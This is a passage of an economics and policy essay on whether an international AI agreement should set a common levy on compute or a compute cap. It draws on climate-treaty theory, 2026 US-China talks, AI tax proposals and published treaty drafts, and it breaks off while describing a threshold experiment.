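# Common AI levies or global compute caps: which form should an international AI agreement take?

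## The two instruments and the climate dispute behind them

States that want to limit dangerous AI development together must first settle what each of them promises. They could agree on a common price, with every state charging a levy on the computing work behind AI systems at or above an agreed rate. They could instead agree on a quantity, capping that computing work for each AI system or for each country. Or, without a central agreement, they could write their own national rules and recognise one another's permits, levies or safety certificates, which economists call linking.

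Much of the thinking about these options comes from climate policy, where the same choice has divided economists since the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set national targets for industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an undated web page that favours a common carbon price, describes how the dispute began. Within a year of Kyoto, the Harvard economist Richard Cooper called the protocol "bound to fail" and proposed a common tax on carbon emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale called it a "dead duck" and proposed a harmonised carbon tax. Most other economists favoured tradable permits. Martin Weitzman, also of Harvard, later made the best-known bargaining argument for a common price, which is that a state voting for a higher price also binds all the others to it.

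*Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, by Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, introduced four papers in 2015. The contributors all favoured a roughly uniform world price on carbon, but they disagreed about how to get a hundred or more governments to a deal that would hold. In three of the papers, they argued that states should negotiate the price directly. In the fourth, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics preferred a global cap with tradable permits, mainly because they thought emissions were easier to monitor than prices.

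### A charge or a limit

An externality is harm to people who take no part in the decision that causes it. In a crowded town centre, for example, each extra car slows all the others a little, but its driver considers only his own delay. If the town council asks people to leave their cars at home, a driver who complies bears the whole inconvenience of taking the bus, while the traffic speeds up too little for anyone to notice. He does best if he drives and everyone else takes the bus, and most drivers can work this out, so the appeal fails. Enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself is called free-riding.

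The council can do better by charging £10 for entry, a price instrument, or by issuing 5,000 permits a day and turning back every car without one, a quantity instrument. If it knew exactly how much each driver valued the trip, it could pick a charge that brought in 5,000 cars, and the two schemes would give the same traffic. Because it does not know, a £10 charge may bring in 3,000 cars or 8,000, though no driver pays more than £10. Permits limit traffic to 5,000 cars, but drivers may end up trading them at £2 or at £60.

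Weitzman worked out the general rule in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who sets a price knows what the last unit of restraint will cost but not how much restraint will follow, while one who sets a quantity knows the amount of restraint but not the cost of the last unit. A quantity is better if the harm from each further unit rises more steeply than the cost of preventing it, and a price is better if the cost rises more steeply.

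For AI, the choice between a levy and a cap depends on disputed facts. If systems become dangerous only past some scale of training, a small overshoot could do enormous damage, and a firm cap looks right. If the danger instead grows gradually with the total amount of computing, and nobody can say how much an economy loses with each data centre it forgoes, a levy avoids the risk of setting a needlessly expensive cap. Researchers have no agreed estimate of how either the danger or the economic loss changes with the amount of computing, so negotiators can use Weitzman's rule to identify what they need to find out, but not yet to choose an instrument.

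### Why a treaty is not a large domestic law

Weitzman's regulator can impose whichever instrument it likes, and so can the town council, because it has wardens and fines. States have no such authority above them, as Gollier and Tirole stress in Cramton and colleagues' symposium, so they have to solve the drivers' problem themselves. A country with 1% of the world's population and average exposure to climate damage pays the full cost of its own emission cuts and receives about 1% of the benefit. If it acts alone, part of the reduction also reappears elsewhere, for example when factories move to countries without a carbon price. This is called leakage.

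Gollier and Tirole cite a calculation by Nordhaus of how low carbon prices would be without coordination. Suppose each country's share of world output is also its share of emissions and of damage. A country that looks only after itself will set a carbon price that covers only its own damage, so a country with a tenth of the world economy sets a tenth of the efficient price. The world average price, weighted by size, is then the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. With ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1², or one tenth. Nordhaus concluded that without any coordination the actual price would settle at about a tenth of the efficient price.

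The same formula can give a more optimistic result for AI. If two equal states did all the advanced development in the world and suffered all the harm, it would give 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and each would set half the efficient levy without any treaty. But this result depends on the assumption that the two states suffer all the harm. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so if an AI disaster struck people everywhere alike, each government would weigh a small part of the damage against the whole of its own gain.

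Treaty negotiators therefore have to secure two things that domestic lawmakers can take for granted. The parties must bargain until each prefers the deal to staying out, and they must be able to check that the others keep to it. Gollier and Tirole also want financial and trade penalties to induce countries to join and comply.

The promise a state makes abroad is separate from the tool it uses at home to keep it, and Cramton and colleagues blame much confusion in the climate debate on people who conflate the two. A country that has promised a minimum carbon price can deliver it through a tax or through a permit market with a price floor, and a country that has promised an emissions total can use a tax to reach it. So the record of the European Union's permit market, good or bad, does not show that the world should negotiate a global cap, and preferring taxes at home is not a reason to favor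 a price treaty.

Under an AI agreement, a state bound by a common levy could tax the use of specialised chips, or it could auction permits for their use and refuse to sell them below the agreed rate. A state bound by a limit on its total computing could hand out permits, or tax computing heavily enough to bring use below the limit.

A price commitment gives countries slightly less freedom in how they comply than a quantity commitment does. Cramton and colleagues point out that a country can meet a quantity commitment with orders and prohibitions alone, but must charge a price to meet a price commitment. Economists count this in favour of the price, since orders usually cut emissions at a higher cost. Having to charge a price is more awkward for AI. A government that licensed its laboratories, tested their systems and shut down the reckless ones without charging a levy could satisfy a treaty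 on quantities, but it would breach a common levy treaty however safe its laboratories were.

### Compute, run ceilings and national quotas

Compute is the computing work that developers use to train or run AI systems. They measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic) or by counting specialised chips. Training is the stage at which a system learns from data, and a training run is one continuous job of this kind. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ in a hundred days, so 100,000 such chips in one run would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁶. Real runs complete somewhat fewer, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from one another.

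Proposals for AI agreements focus on compute because the other inputs, data and algorithms, are much harder to control. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical goods with few suppliers. Nvidia and a few other companies design the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. The largest training runs also need tens of thousands of closely connected chips or more, at sites that use as much electricity as a city and are difficult to hide. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A limit that covers the most dangerous systems one year may therefore miss them a few years later.

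"Compute cap" can mean two different kinds of treaty. One is a run ceiling, which limits the compute of any single training run and is the same in every state. If the parties set it at 10²⁷ operations, a state could still own any number of data centres and carry out a hundred runs just below the limit. The ceiling would affect only the few developers that wanted to train something larger, and it would not restrict the ordinary use of finished systems.

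A national quota limits the total compute that one state may hold or use, and the limit may differ between states. It restricts the overall scale of a country's AI activity, which can include the everyday use of AI systems in offices and hospitals. But it does not by itself prevent a state from using its entire allowance on one very large run. A treaty could combine a quota with a run ceiling, but states would then have to negotiate the terms of both.

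Economists disagree about whether a common carbon price would be easier to negotiate than a global cap. Gollier and Tirole count *n* + 1 figures for a treaty among *n* countries in either case. A cap requires a global total and an allocation for each country, while a common price with payments to poorer countries requires the price and *n* payments. Cramton and colleagues reply that one formula could settle all the payments at once. They call a global total a common aspiration because it commits nobody until the parties have divided it. Drawing on laboratory experiments and on villages that manage shared land, they argue that an "I will if you will" commitment that every party makes in the same terms sustains cooperation.

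By that test, a run ceiling belongs with the common price, even though it is a quantity. It is a single number that applies to everyone, and each state can offer to accept it if the others do. Kyoto's targets were national quotas, and supporters of a common price objected mainly to dividing the total among countries. That objection applies just as strongly to national compute quotas, but not to a run ceiling, which has no close counterpart in the climate talks.

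### Diplomacy as of December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not set a levy on compute or a cap of either kind. The most important talks are between the United States and China. After Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level steps were important. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out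 that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treated this as a rejection of global rules.

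A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a new element. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military pledge. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

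Compute did come up that week, but as part of the rivalry between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He and his colleagues see chips as something the United States can withhold from China, rather than something both countries would agree to limit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

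On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Those methods would be useful in any of the three kinds of agreement. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and will not be there to press for them.

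When the Bridgetown participants discussed compute directly, they wanted more of it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal that governments, businesses and philanthropies build shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

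## The case for a common levy

In *Toward a Real Treaty on Global Warming* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998), Richard Cooper proposed a common emissions tax after considering how countries might divide a world emissions total. If targets were based on past emissions, the biggest polluters would receive the biggest allowances, and poorer countries that expect to burn more fuel as they grow would not sign. Basing targets on population would force rich countries to buy allowances from poor ones on a scale their voters would never accept. Cooper saw little hope of a compromise between the two, so he proposed that states agree on actions rather than results. Each would charge the same tax on emissions and keep the money.

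### Steadier prices and less to steal

Nordhaus argued in *To Tax or Not to Tax* (2007) that permits also have a practical drawback, which is that their prices are volatile. Regulators fix the number of permits in advance, and power stations cannot quickly change the fuel they burn, so shifts in demand cause sharp changes in price. During 2006, European permits traded between $44 and $143 per ton of carbon, and they lost more than 70% of their value in one month after news about the rules. The price of American permits for sulphur dioxide varied by a factor of 12 between 2001 and 2006. The price of a tradable compute quota would probably be volatile too, since demand for AI chips also changes quickly and a laboratory cannot rebuild a data centre in a month. Under a levy, a laboratory would at least know the charge when it plans.

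Tradable permits are also worth stealing. Nordhaus gave the example of Nigeria, which emitted about 100 million tons of carbon a year. If a treaty gave it permits for that amount and they sold at $20 a ton, whoever controlled them could raise $2 billion a year abroad, in a country that earned only $600 million from exports other than oil. A tax whose revenue stays at home creates no such asset. Governments also have more reason to catch cheating under a tax, because a firm that evades it takes money from its own treasury, whereas one that under-reports emissions in an international permit market can sell its spare permits to foreigners, which makes its country richer.

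A levy also needs no historical baseline, because every country starts from zero. Kyoto's negotiators measured targets from 1990 emissions, but the limits applied only from 2008, when that baseline was badly out of date. The problem would be much worse for compute. A treaty signed in 2026 with a seven-year-old baseline, like Kyoto's, would measure quotas from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

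One of Nordhaus's main arguments for a carbon tax applies less easily to AI. Climate damage depends on the stock of greenhouse gases built up over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next ton. Weitzman's 1974 rule favours a price in that case. If the danger in AI comes from a single training run that passes some threshold, the harm can jump within a year. Nordhaus also conceded that a tax puts no explicit limit on emissions, and that governments might go on arguing about rates and definitions while the problem got worse.

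### Weitzman's three tests

In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, his contribution to the 2015 symposium, Weitzman asked what properties an instrument needs if sovereign states are to negotiate over it. It should produce restraint at the lowest cost, give negotiators one natural thing to bargain over, and contain what he called a countervailing force, a self-interested reason for a state to favour more restraint.

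He judged a common price and tradable permits equal on cost. If one firm can cut a unit of emissions for $5 and another only for $50, the first should make the cut. A common price achieves this because each firm cuts emissions until cutting the next unit would cost more than the charge. Permits achieve it too, if firms can trade them across borders.

Weitzman's argument about bargaining rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. Two people who have to meet in a strange city without phoning each other will probably both try the main railway station, because it stands out. Weitzman thought a single world price would stand out to negotiators in the same way, and that states would find it fair because everyone faces the same charge. He admitted he could not prove this. His main evidence was that Kyoto's approach, with a separate emissions target for each country, had broken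 down.

Compute is a less tidy focal point than carbon. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same in every country, but chips perform arithmetic at several levels of precision, and a modern AI chip can do many more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones. Before states could agree on one rate, they would have to agree on what they were charging for, and a state whose chips did badly under a proposed definition would object.

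Gollier and Tirole object that a common price also requires a payment to each poorer country, but Weitzman expected these payments to be small. Suppose a state's firms use 100 units of compute, and a levy of $10 a unit persuades them to use 90. The state collects and keeps $900, so its loss is only the profit on the ten units its firms gave up. That profit ranged from almost nothing on the least useful unit to about $10 on the most useful, so the loss is about $50, and a payment of $50 would leave the state no worse off. Under tradable permits at the same price, the same state with permits for only 60 units would have to buy 30 abroad for $300.

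### The countervailing force

Weitzman thought this countervailing force was arguably the most important property of a common price. A state bargaining over its own cap wants the largest one it can get, since a small cap costs it money and mostly benefits others. When it bargains over a common price, it still dislikes paying, but a higher price also makes everyone else cut back. Weitzman had already modelled this formally in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help* (2014), and a simplified version takes only a few lines.

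In a model of *n* identical states, each state gains *b* from every unit of restraint anywhere in the world. Restraining itself by *a* units costs a state (*c*/2)*a*², so the marginal cost is *ca*, which rises as *a* rises. If the state charges a levy of *p*, its firms cut back until the marginal cost equals the levy, so *ca* = *p* and *a* = *p*/*c*. The state keeps the revenue, so the payments are neither a net gain nor a net loss to it.

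A state acting alone gains only *b* from its next unit of restraint, so it stops when that unit costs *b* and sets *p* = *b*.

Now let it choose a levy that binds everyone. World restraint becomes *np*/*c*, and the state's net gain is

*nbp*/*c* − *p*²/(2*c*).

Each state's net gain is largest when *p* = *nb*. Since the states are identical, the world's net gain is *n* times as large and peaks at the same levy, so a self-interested state will propose the levy that is best for the world.

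With ten states and *b* = *c* = 1, a state acting alone sets a levy of 1, but it would vote for a common rate of 10. If every state sets a levy of 1, world restraint is 10 units and each state's net gain is 9.5. If every state sets a levy of 10, world restraint is 100 units and each state's net gain is 50.

The force affects how a state votes but does not make it comply afterwards. If nine of the ten states charge 10 and the tenth secretly goes back to charging 1, world restraint falls only to 91 units, and the tenth state's net gain rises from 50 to 90.5. Weitzman overstated the case when he described the uniform price as having a built-in self-enforcing mechanism. Later in the same article he wrote that a price treaty needs a serious compliance mechanism, which he thought might have to be tariffs on imports from countries that break it.

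### When states differ

Real states are not identical. Suppose five states of equal size, with *c* = 1, gain 0, 1, 1, 1 and 7 from each unit of restraint. Each state wants a common levy of five times its own benefit, so they vote for 0, 5, 5, 5 and 35. The majority outcome is 5, but the best levy for the world is 10, the sum of the five benefits.

| State's benefit per unit | Levy it votes for | Net gain with no treaty | Net gain at a levy of 5 | Net gain at a levy of 10 |
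|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −12.5 | −50 |
| 1 (three states, each) | 5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 35 | 45.5 | 162.5 | 300 |
| All five together | | 74 | 187.5 | 250 |

The vote still does much better than no treaty, and captures three quarters of the largest possible gain. But it leaves the state that cares nothing about the problem worse off, so that state has no reason to join. At the ideal levy of 10, the three middle states would also be worse off than with no treaty. The state with the most to gain could pay the other four to accept that levy and still come out far ahead, but the parties would then be negotiating payments again. Weitzman shows that, in general, majority voting comes close to the best price only when the median benefit per person is close to the mean, and here the median is 1 and the mean is 2.

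For AI, the larger problem is that compute is so unevenly spread. A state with much of the world's compute bears much of the cost of any common levy. A state with a share *s* of the cost and a share *h* of the benefit will vote for *h*/*s* times the best levy for the world. Suppose that the benefit of restraint falls equally on everyone alive. A country with 4% of the world's people, about the share of the United States, and half of the AI compute would vote for 8% of the best levy. Acting alone it would set 4%, so the countervailing force only doubles a very small number. A country with 1% of the people and a thousandth of the compute would vote for ten times the best levy. A world vote could therefore produce a high rate, but the country with half the compute would not submit to it. Weitzman knew that his voting assembly did not exist and called it a "heroic assumption" that states would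 give up their powers to one.

He also asked whether the same force could work for a cap. It could if every state had already accepted a fixed share of the world total and they voted only on the total, because a state that asked for a higher total would be letting everyone else emit more too. But the force would be absent when the states negotiated the shares, because each would want a bigger one. This is an argument against national quotas but not against a run ceiling, since a lower ceiling requested by one state would apply to all the others as well. Weitzman concluded that there was "no airtight logic" for prices over quantities, only a series of partial arguments.

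Cooper worried that legislatures, which guard the power to tax more jealously than almost any other, might refuse to let diplomats set a rate. In the United States, the Constitution requires revenue bills to begin in the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. Weitzman replies that the treaty need only set a minimum price, which a country can meet without a tax. Legislatures could still object to foreigners deciding how much their country's firms must pay. Nordhaus points out that governments have accepted this in other areas, since they negotiate tariffs with one another and the European Union harmonises some taxes among its members.

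### Who wants to tax AI

Economists, politicians and some AI companies now propose taxes on AI, but mostly as national measures and for reasons that have little to do with dangerous systems. In their survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish three purposes for these taxes: to discourage harm, to share out the gains and costs of AI, and to pay for regulators.

Sharing out the gains gets most of the political attention because governments depend on taxing wages, and if AI replaces workers, that revenue shrinks just as more people need help. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists several responses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a tax on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. So has Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, who would charge an unspecified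 fraction of a cent per unit and put the money into a public fund. OpenAI suggested raising taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or considering new ones on automated labour.

Some economists would rather correct the existing tax system than add a new tax to it. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) estimates the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, a gap that encourages firms to automate even where machines are no better than people. In Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka's model (*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, 2026), a tax on AI itself becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider moving to manual jobs.

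Simon Johnson of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax was a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). However, Johnson wants to slow the replacement of workers, which is different from slowing the training of dangerous systems.

In their survey, Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk as an externality. The developers of the most advanced models take the profits, while everyone else, including future generations, bears the risk. But they propose no tax rate for this harm because nobody can reliably estimate its probability. To address the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that such a tax doesn't put a price on any particular risky act.

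What a government should tax depends on the purpose of the levy. A levy on tokens falls on finished systems in use, so it would miss most of the computing that goes into training new ones. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, accepts that a tax on computing operations (FLOP) may be easier to audit, but prefers tokens because they track the economic value that AI displaces more steadily. For a treaty about dangerous development, FLOP is the better thing to tax, because the concern is how much computing goes into a system rather than how much output it later produces. The design in Faivre and Cen's survey that is closest to a common levy is a charge per unit of data-centre computing, which would cover both training and use. It would have to include firms' own data centres, or the largest laboratories would escape it by building more of them.

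### What the critics answer

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support token taxes on final consumers, with business users exempt, but oppose taxes on compute, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht explains the reasoning, which goes back to the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A government that needs money should tax what people consume, not the goods that firms use to make other goods. Computing is used in drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and a tax on it raises the cost of all of these before the economy has grown.

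This is a good argument against taxing compute to raise money, but it assumes that the input does no harm to outsiders. Steel and coal are both inputs, and an economist who opposes a tax on steel can support one on coal because coal smoke damages other people's lungs. Albrecht replies that compute may well benefit outsiders, since each firm's experience makes the technology cheaper for others, and that the right tax might even be a subsidy. He also distrusts arguments from externalities in general, including his own. The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether more computing does outsiders net harm, and states that negotiate a treaty to limit dangerous AI have already decided that at least some of it does.

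Korinek and Lockwood take a different view of a later stage, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest almost everything. These systems would generate little consumption or taxable profit, so governments might have to tax the resources the systems accumulate, including data centres.

Critics also doubt that a compute tax would raise much. According to Albrecht, Korinek expects only "a little bit of money", because spending on compute is small relative to the economy. Low revenue is a problem for anyone who wants the tax to fund a universal income, but much less of one if the purpose is to slow dangerous development. Even then, states might be readier to sign if they expected large revenue.

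The computing to be taxed is also hard to define, because a chip that trains a language model can also render a video game, and even a phone correcting spelling uses computation. Albrecht expects that a narrow definition would let firms relabel their work, and that a broad one would tax everything with a processor. A treaty could reduce the difficulty by covering only large sites with specialised chips, but Faivre and Cen warn that firms restructure themselves to stay just below any threshold.

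The most common practical objection is that firms will move. Albrecht predicts that an American compute tax would send training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. This objection to a national tax supports a common one, because a laboratory gains nothing by moving between two countries that charge the same. Faivre and Cen agree that coordination would reduce this leakage. A Taipei Times (2025) commentary on taxing AI's emissions reached the same conclusion, but saw little chance that the United States and China would take part. Governments could also cancel out the levy by subsidising the firms that pay it.

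Even a levy that every state faithfully charged might not stop the training runs that worry people most. A laboratory that expects a new model to earn $10 billion and needs $1 billion of computing to train it would still go ahead if a 50% levy added $500 million to the bill. Faivre and Cen describe the danger that firms come to see a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on, and they count unsafe AI development among the most troubling cases. A levy would do more to discourage the many barely profitable projects, most of which are ordinary commercial uses.

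### No draft treaty

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a draft treaty for a common levy on AI compute, though a few people have suggested similar ideas in general terms. fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment, floated a harmonised AI tax modelled on the global minimum tax on corporate profits. Laurence Tubiana, an architect of the Paris climate agreement, proposed taxing AI and cryptocurrencies to pay for climate action, according to Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* would raise the minimum tax for the most profitable digital companies. Because this tax falls on profits, a laboratory that spent all its income on bigger training runs could owe very little.

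The closest thing to a common levy now under negotiation is a United Nations draft protocol. Bloomberg Law's *UN Draft Treaty Would Expand Nations' Rights to Tax Tech Giants* (2026) describes the draft, dated 5 May, which would let countries tax technology companies according to where their users are. It covers cloud computing, and Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) presents the UN talks as a way for governments to get a share of the profits from AI. But the protocol is about which countries may tax a company, while a common levy would need an agreed charge on compute itself.

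The United States wants to keep AI out of the parallel talks on taxing the digital economy at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rebecca Burch, the Treasury official who leads the US delegation, said in June that including AI would stop the talks from ever getting past defining the problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

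## The case for a global compute cap

Supporters of a compute cap, unlike supporters of a levy, have written complete treaty texts. Their main tool is a limit on the compute used in any single training run, and their main reason is that some mistakes cannot be undone.

Supporters of a cap argue that a treaty has to fix in advance how large a training run anyone may attempt, because a laboratory that expects enough from a very large run will pay a levy and go ahead. For most harms, a government that set its levy too low could see the results and raise it, as a town can raise a congestion charge that leaves too much traffic. Raising the levy would not help if a single run had already produced a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at every kind of mental work) that its developers could not control.

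A levy could in principle be high enough to deter even that laboratory, but to set it, negotiators would have to know what the most optimistic developer in the world thinks superintelligence is worth. A charge that high would also stop thousands of harmless projects unless it applied only to the largest runs. If it then deterred all of those runs, it would in effect be a run ceiling.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver does not know where the edge is, only that it is getting closer, so he should brake early. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. He and his colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computing goes into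 them, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because governments would then have to control every copy and every use. The amount of computing a training run will use, however, can be estimated before it starts.

How convincing this argument is depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and his colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the chance near zero has little reason to accept a cap and would probably prefer a levy or nothing.

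### An early draft

Miotti and Wasil (2023) set out an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, for military as well as civilian purposes. Between 10²¹ operations and that limit, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they used. This would cover a small training run that turned out to be dangerous, though a developer might not know it had broken the ban until the run was over.

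States would also report where they keep large concentrations of AI chips, rehearse emergency plans for halting a run in progress, set up a hotline and protect whistleblowers. They would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing. A new agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

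The draft left much of this to be agreed later. It committed states only to negotiate in good faith over the agency that would enforce it. If a state broke the rules, the draft provided for little beyond talks and a report to the UN Security Council.

### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) filled in most of what Miotti left open. They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

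They also set the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this ceiling. People could keep using these models, but nobody could spend more than 10²³ operations on training them further. Before a new run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run on site and in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

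Governments can enforce such a ceiling only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities and register it, then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size needs about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years to complete 10²⁴. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but reaching the ceiling would be impractical.

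The most contentious part of the agreement would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned one. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues point out that American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946.

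The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an executive council. The council would act only by consensus, and it could veto the technical body's decisions and amend the text without a vote of the other parties. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by the state of the technology. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect most other countries to join, partly because outsiders would lose access to AI chips.

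A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same ceiling but divides power among more countries. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states, and decides most matters by majority. Smaller countries might find this fairer, but the other members could outvote both the United States and China on where to set the ceiling.

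Under either draft, punishment starts with measures such as sanctions. The MIRI agreement also lets members sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, and the other members agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all of this at once, so they propose six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then open secure channels between their officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of very large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage, and the last two are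 for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not announced any plan to warn each other of training runs.

### One number for every state

The ceiling in these drafts is the same for every country, so Weitzman's objection to bargaining over a separate quantity for each does not apply. A state that fears its rivals' largest training runs also has a selfish reason to propose a low ceiling.

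If the danger in AI lies in one very large run, a treaty can limit the size of each run without limiting total compute. The comparison with climate policy makes this option easy to miss. No single power station can cause dangerous warming, so a limit on each one would achieve little if countries could build as many as they liked.

The burden would still be unequal. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would stop the leading American and Chinese laboratories from training new general models of the kind they now sell, while countries without such laboratories would give up very little. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead. Governments would probably bargain over compensation, as they would under a common price, but they would not have to agree on a separate limit for each country.

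As with a levy, negotiators would also need to agree on what counts as an operation. Miotti defines it as a calculation on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16-bit operations or count the operations actually performed, whichever gives the higher figure. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers in full and prohibit it. Under Miotti's definition, the same run would come to 0.75 × 10²⁴ operations and be legal, if negotiators converted in proportion to the number of bits. The dispute matters, but negotiators would only have to settle it once for everybody.

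Weitzman's objection applies in full to national quotas, and one clause of the MIRI agreement comes close to creating them. Under that clause, the executive council may limit the world's yearly production of AI chips so that no country can stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving. Scher and colleagues would let members trade chips fairly freely, so the market would divide the limited supply. But if prices rose sharply, countries that could no longer afford chips would probably demand guaranteed shares, and negotiators would then be dividing the total supply among countries.

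### When the danger line is certain

A state has an incentive to free-ride when its own lapse makes little difference to the harm it suffers. A known danger threshold can change this. If every other state does its share and one state's lapse would push the world over the threshold, that state would bring the disaster on itself as well.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten counters at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each counter bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 counters, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither was binding.

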